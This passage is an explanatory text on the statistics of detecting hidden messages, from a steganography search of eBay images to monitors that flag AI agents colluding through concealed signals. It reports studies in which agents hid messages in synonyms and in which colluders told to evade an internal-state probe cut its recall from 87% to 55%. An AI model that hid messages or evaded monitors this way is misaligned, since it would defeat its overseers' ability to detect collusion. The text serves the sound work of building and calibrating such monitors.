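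These programs mainly hide a message in the last binary digit of the numbers that encode a picture. Changing that digit turns a 2 into a 3 or a 3 into a 2, but never a 3 into a 4. An encrypted message has about as many zeros as ones, so hiding one makes the two numbers in each pair about equally common. If an image contained 1,000 twos and 600 threes, and the program wrote message bits over all of them, there would be about 800 of each. Provos and Honeyman used a chi-squared test to compare the frequencies in each pair with their average, and flagged images in which they were suspiciously close.

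The test flagged about 17,000 of the eBay images, or about 0.85%, 15,000 of them for JPHide. It had raised no false alarms on about 1,500 photographs from a digital camera, which suggested a false positive rate below 0.2%. At a rate of 0.85%, the chance of no false alarms among 1,500 photographs would be less than one in 300,000, so the small sample does not explain the difference. The eBay images were of a different kind. Many were of low quality, and the false alarms that Provos and Honeyman examined included a drawing and a painting with a plain background.

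To check whether any of the alarms were real, they tried to extract messages from all 15,000 images flagged for JPHide, using a cluster of 60 computers to guess passwords from a dictionary. The attack found the test images they had planted with known passwords, but no genuine messages.

Provos and Honeyman thought it unlikely that all the users had chosen strong passwords, since an earlier study had guessed nearly 25% of people's passwords. If a quarter of the passwords here were also guessable and 11 of the flagged images contained real messages, the chance of guessing at least one password would have been 96%. So there were probably fewer than 11 real messages, which implies a PPV below 0.1% for JPHide alarms.

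Provos and Honeyman concluded that there was probably no significant use of steganography on the internet. This goes further than their evidence, which came from one website and three programs. Their test also could not detect a newer version of OutGuess that was already available. The search is good evidence that people were not routinely using the older programs to hide messages in eBay pictures.

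### A thousand candidate secrets

Guessing passwords can also cause false alarms. Suppose each wrong password has a 0.001 probability of producing something that looks like a message. An auditor who tries 1,000 wrong passwords should expect about one match and has a 63% chance of getting at least one, so a single match is almost no evidence of a hidden message.

Provos and Honeyman had this problem with OutGuess, whose hidden header contains little that can confirm a password guess. With a large dictionary, they found candidate passwords for every image. JPHide's header contains at least 40 bits for checking a password, so a wrong one passes with a probability of about one in a trillion. Trying one of their dictionaries, which had 577,000 words, on each of 15,000 images would take 8.7 billion guesses and produce about 0.008 false matches, so a JPHide match would still have been convincing.

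The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which Sproat used for his twelve measures of ancient symbols. With 1,000 secrets and a 5% limit on the chance of any false match, it requires a p-value below 0.05/1,000, or 0.00005.

The Bonferroni correction is too strict for a million transcripts because it would require a p-value below 0.00000005, which few real signals are strong enough to reach. An operator who can tolerate some false alarms can use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of alarms that are false. The operator chooses an acceptable share, q, ranks the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most kq/m, and flags the first k cases. If q is 50% and the procedure flags 90 cases in a million, the cut-off is 90 × 0.5/1,000,000, or 0.0045%, and about half the alarms would be real.

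The operator can use this procedure without knowing how common signals are, but it needs accurate p-values for very rare results. A p-value calculated by ranking a text among n innocent ones cannot be lower than 1/(n + 1), so reaching 0.0045% takes at least 22,000 innocent texts.

### Monitoring that never stops

A monitor that follows an agent for months tests the same hypothesis over and over. If it recalculates an ordinary p-value after every message and raises an alarm whenever the value falls below 0.05, it will eventually flag almost every innocent agent. Even ten evenly spaced checks raise the false positive rate from 5% to about 19%.

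Rose and colleagues describe tests that remain valid under continuous monitoring. They work like a series of bets against the agent's innocence. The monitor starts with a stake of 1, and each observation multiplies the stake by some number. If the agent is innocent, that number averages at most 1, so the stake has no tendency to grow. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the stake ever reaches 1/α is then at most α, however long the monitoring lasts.

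A likelihood ratio can serve as the multiplier. In the coin-toss test of the lender's word counts, the ratio is 1.5 for a match and 0.5 for a mismatch. These average 1 if word counts have nothing to do with defaults. For a false positive rate of 1%, the monitor raises the alarm when the stake reaches 100. If the code is in use and matches 75% of the time, this takes about 37 summaries on average. For a rate of 0.0045%, the stake has to reach about 22,000, which takes fewer than 80 summaries on average. Collecting about twice as much text reduces the false positive rate more than 200-fold.

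Combining evidence in this way is probably the most practical way to handle rare signals, provided that the same sender keeps signalling. Rose and colleagues recommend it after reporting the 38% recall on their harder tasks, but they have not yet tested it at scale. The method also depends on a reasonable guess about how strong the code is. If the code matches only 55% of the time, the same bets usually shrink the stake.

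An auditor without a likelihood ratio can turn a p-value into a multiplier for the stake. One valid formula is 1/(2√p), which gives 5 for a p-value of 0.01 and 0.5 for a p-value of 1. Three observations in a row with p-values of 0.01 would raise the stake from 1 to 125, enough for an alarm at the 1% level. This works only if each p-value is valid given everything that came before. To get a p-value from a probe's score, the auditor has to compare it with enough scores from innocent outputs, even if the score already lies between 0 and 1.

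The guarantee also applies to each agent separately, so an operator who monitors a million innocent agents with a 1% false-alarm rate could still get 10,000 false alarms. If the null model is wrong, for example because an innocent agent has an unusual style, the stake may keep growing until the monitor flags the agent.

A simpler approach is possible when conversations have a fixed length. Mohsin and Rahman set a threshold that only 1% of honest committees would cross at any point in four rounds of discussion. The improved probe caught 93% of attempts during the discussion, with a false positive rate of 0.8%. It usually raised the alarm in the round when the secret instruction arrived, so this result is mostly evidence of how fast it can detect an instruction.

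### When the wording changes

To set a threshold, an auditor can score a sample of innocent texts and pick a value that few of them exceed. With 999 innocent texts and a target false alarm rate of 1%, the threshold is the tenth-highest score. A new innocent text then has a 1% chance of scoring higher, but only if it comes from the same source as the 999.

Mohsin and Rahman found that merely rewording the agents' instructions raised the false positive rate above its target, because innocent agents given unfamiliar wording scored higher than expected. They fixed this by setting the threshold using episodes whose wording the probe had not seen in training. The actual rate was then 1.0% for a target of 1% and 5.6% for a target of 5%.

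Larger changes caused larger errors. Moving the improved probe from committees to code reviews without adjusting the threshold raised the false positive rate from 1% to 2.5%, and moving it in the other direction raised the rate to 4.0%. In the experiment with goals trained into the model's weights, the threshold that flagged 1% of innocent episodes on the original benchmark flagged 21% of runs with the honestly trained version of the model and 28% of runs with the untrained version. The AUROC in that experiment was still above 0.99, because the scores of innocent and colluding agents had all risen. This left their ranking intact but made the old threshold useless. A monitor that flagged 28% of innocent transcripts would raise 280,000 false alarms per million innocent transcripts.

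Scores can also fall. When Mohsin and Rahman told the agents that a monitor was examining their internal states, recall dropped from 87% to 71%, and to 55% when they also told the colluders to evade it. False alarms almost disappeared at the same time. Recall dropped mostly because scores fell overall, and resetting the threshold recovered much of the loss.

The remedy is to reset the threshold using innocent text from the new source, which requires no examples of collusion. An operator can even use live traffic to set the threshold for a 1% false alarm rate, because a few hidden signals among a million transcripts hardly affect it. This doesn't work for a rate of 0.0045%, because the threshold then depends on the 45 highest scores. Many of those may come from real signals, which would make the threshold too high.

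A test can miss this problem if it varies the attacks but not the innocent cases. Axelsson describes an evaluation for the US defence research agency DARPA in which detectors caught far fewer attacks when the attacks were of unfamiliar kinds, but raised no more false alarms. Axelsson suspected this was because the background traffic had stayed the same.

### A cheap screen and a costly follow-up

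The best evidence of a hidden message comes from experiments on the receiver, which take too many resources to run on a million transcripts. An operator might be able to run them on the 10,044 that the monitor flagged. Suppose these experiments have a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. If their errors are independent of the monitor's, they will confirm about 40 of the 45 real signals and about 10 of the 9,999 false alarms, for a PPV of 80%. Even with a false positive rate of 0.4%, about half the confirmed alarms would be real, because the prevalence is 0.45% among the flagged transcripts, compared with 0.01% among all transcripts.

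The follow-up can't catch the 55 signals that the monitor missed. Dimgba and Williams found an extreme case of this problem when they tried to destroy hidden messages by rewriting the text. When they rewrote every response, the receiver could not fully recover 103 of 104 messages hidden in synonyms. When they rewrote only the responses that their detector flagged at its strict threshold, they disrupted just one, because the detector missed nearly all the messages. The looser threshold let them disrupt more messages, but the system then also rewrote every clean response that the detector wrongly flagged.

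The more serious risk is that both stages flag the same innocent texts. Multiplying their false positive rates, 1% and 0.1%, gives one false alarm per 100,000 innocent texts, but only if the follow-up is no more likely to flag an innocent text that the monitor flagged than any other innocent text. The two collusion detectors that Mohsin and Rahman tested both flagged agents who had refused to collude, so using one to confirm the other would not clear those agents. Suppose 1,000 of the 9,999 false alarms come from innocent agents of this kind, and the follow-up flags 85% of them. About 860 false alarms then remain instead of 10, and the PPV falls from 80% to under 5%.

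A good follow-up therefore relies on a different kind of evidence from the first test. Provos and Honeyman followed up their statistical test by trying passwords. A plain background could cause a false alarm in the statistical test, but it did not make a wrong password more likely to match. By contrast, a second probe trained on the same examples as the first would probably respond to the same irrelevant features.

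An auditor can measure how far the monitor's and the follow-up's errors overlap by running the follow-up on innocent transcripts that the monitor has flagged. A random sample of innocent transcripts would contain too few of these difficult cases. To show that the follow-up's false positive rate on flagged transcripts is below 0.4%, the auditor would need to test about 750 of them without a false alarm. If the monitor flags 1% of innocent text, the auditor would have to screen about 75,000 transcripts known to be innocent to find those 750.
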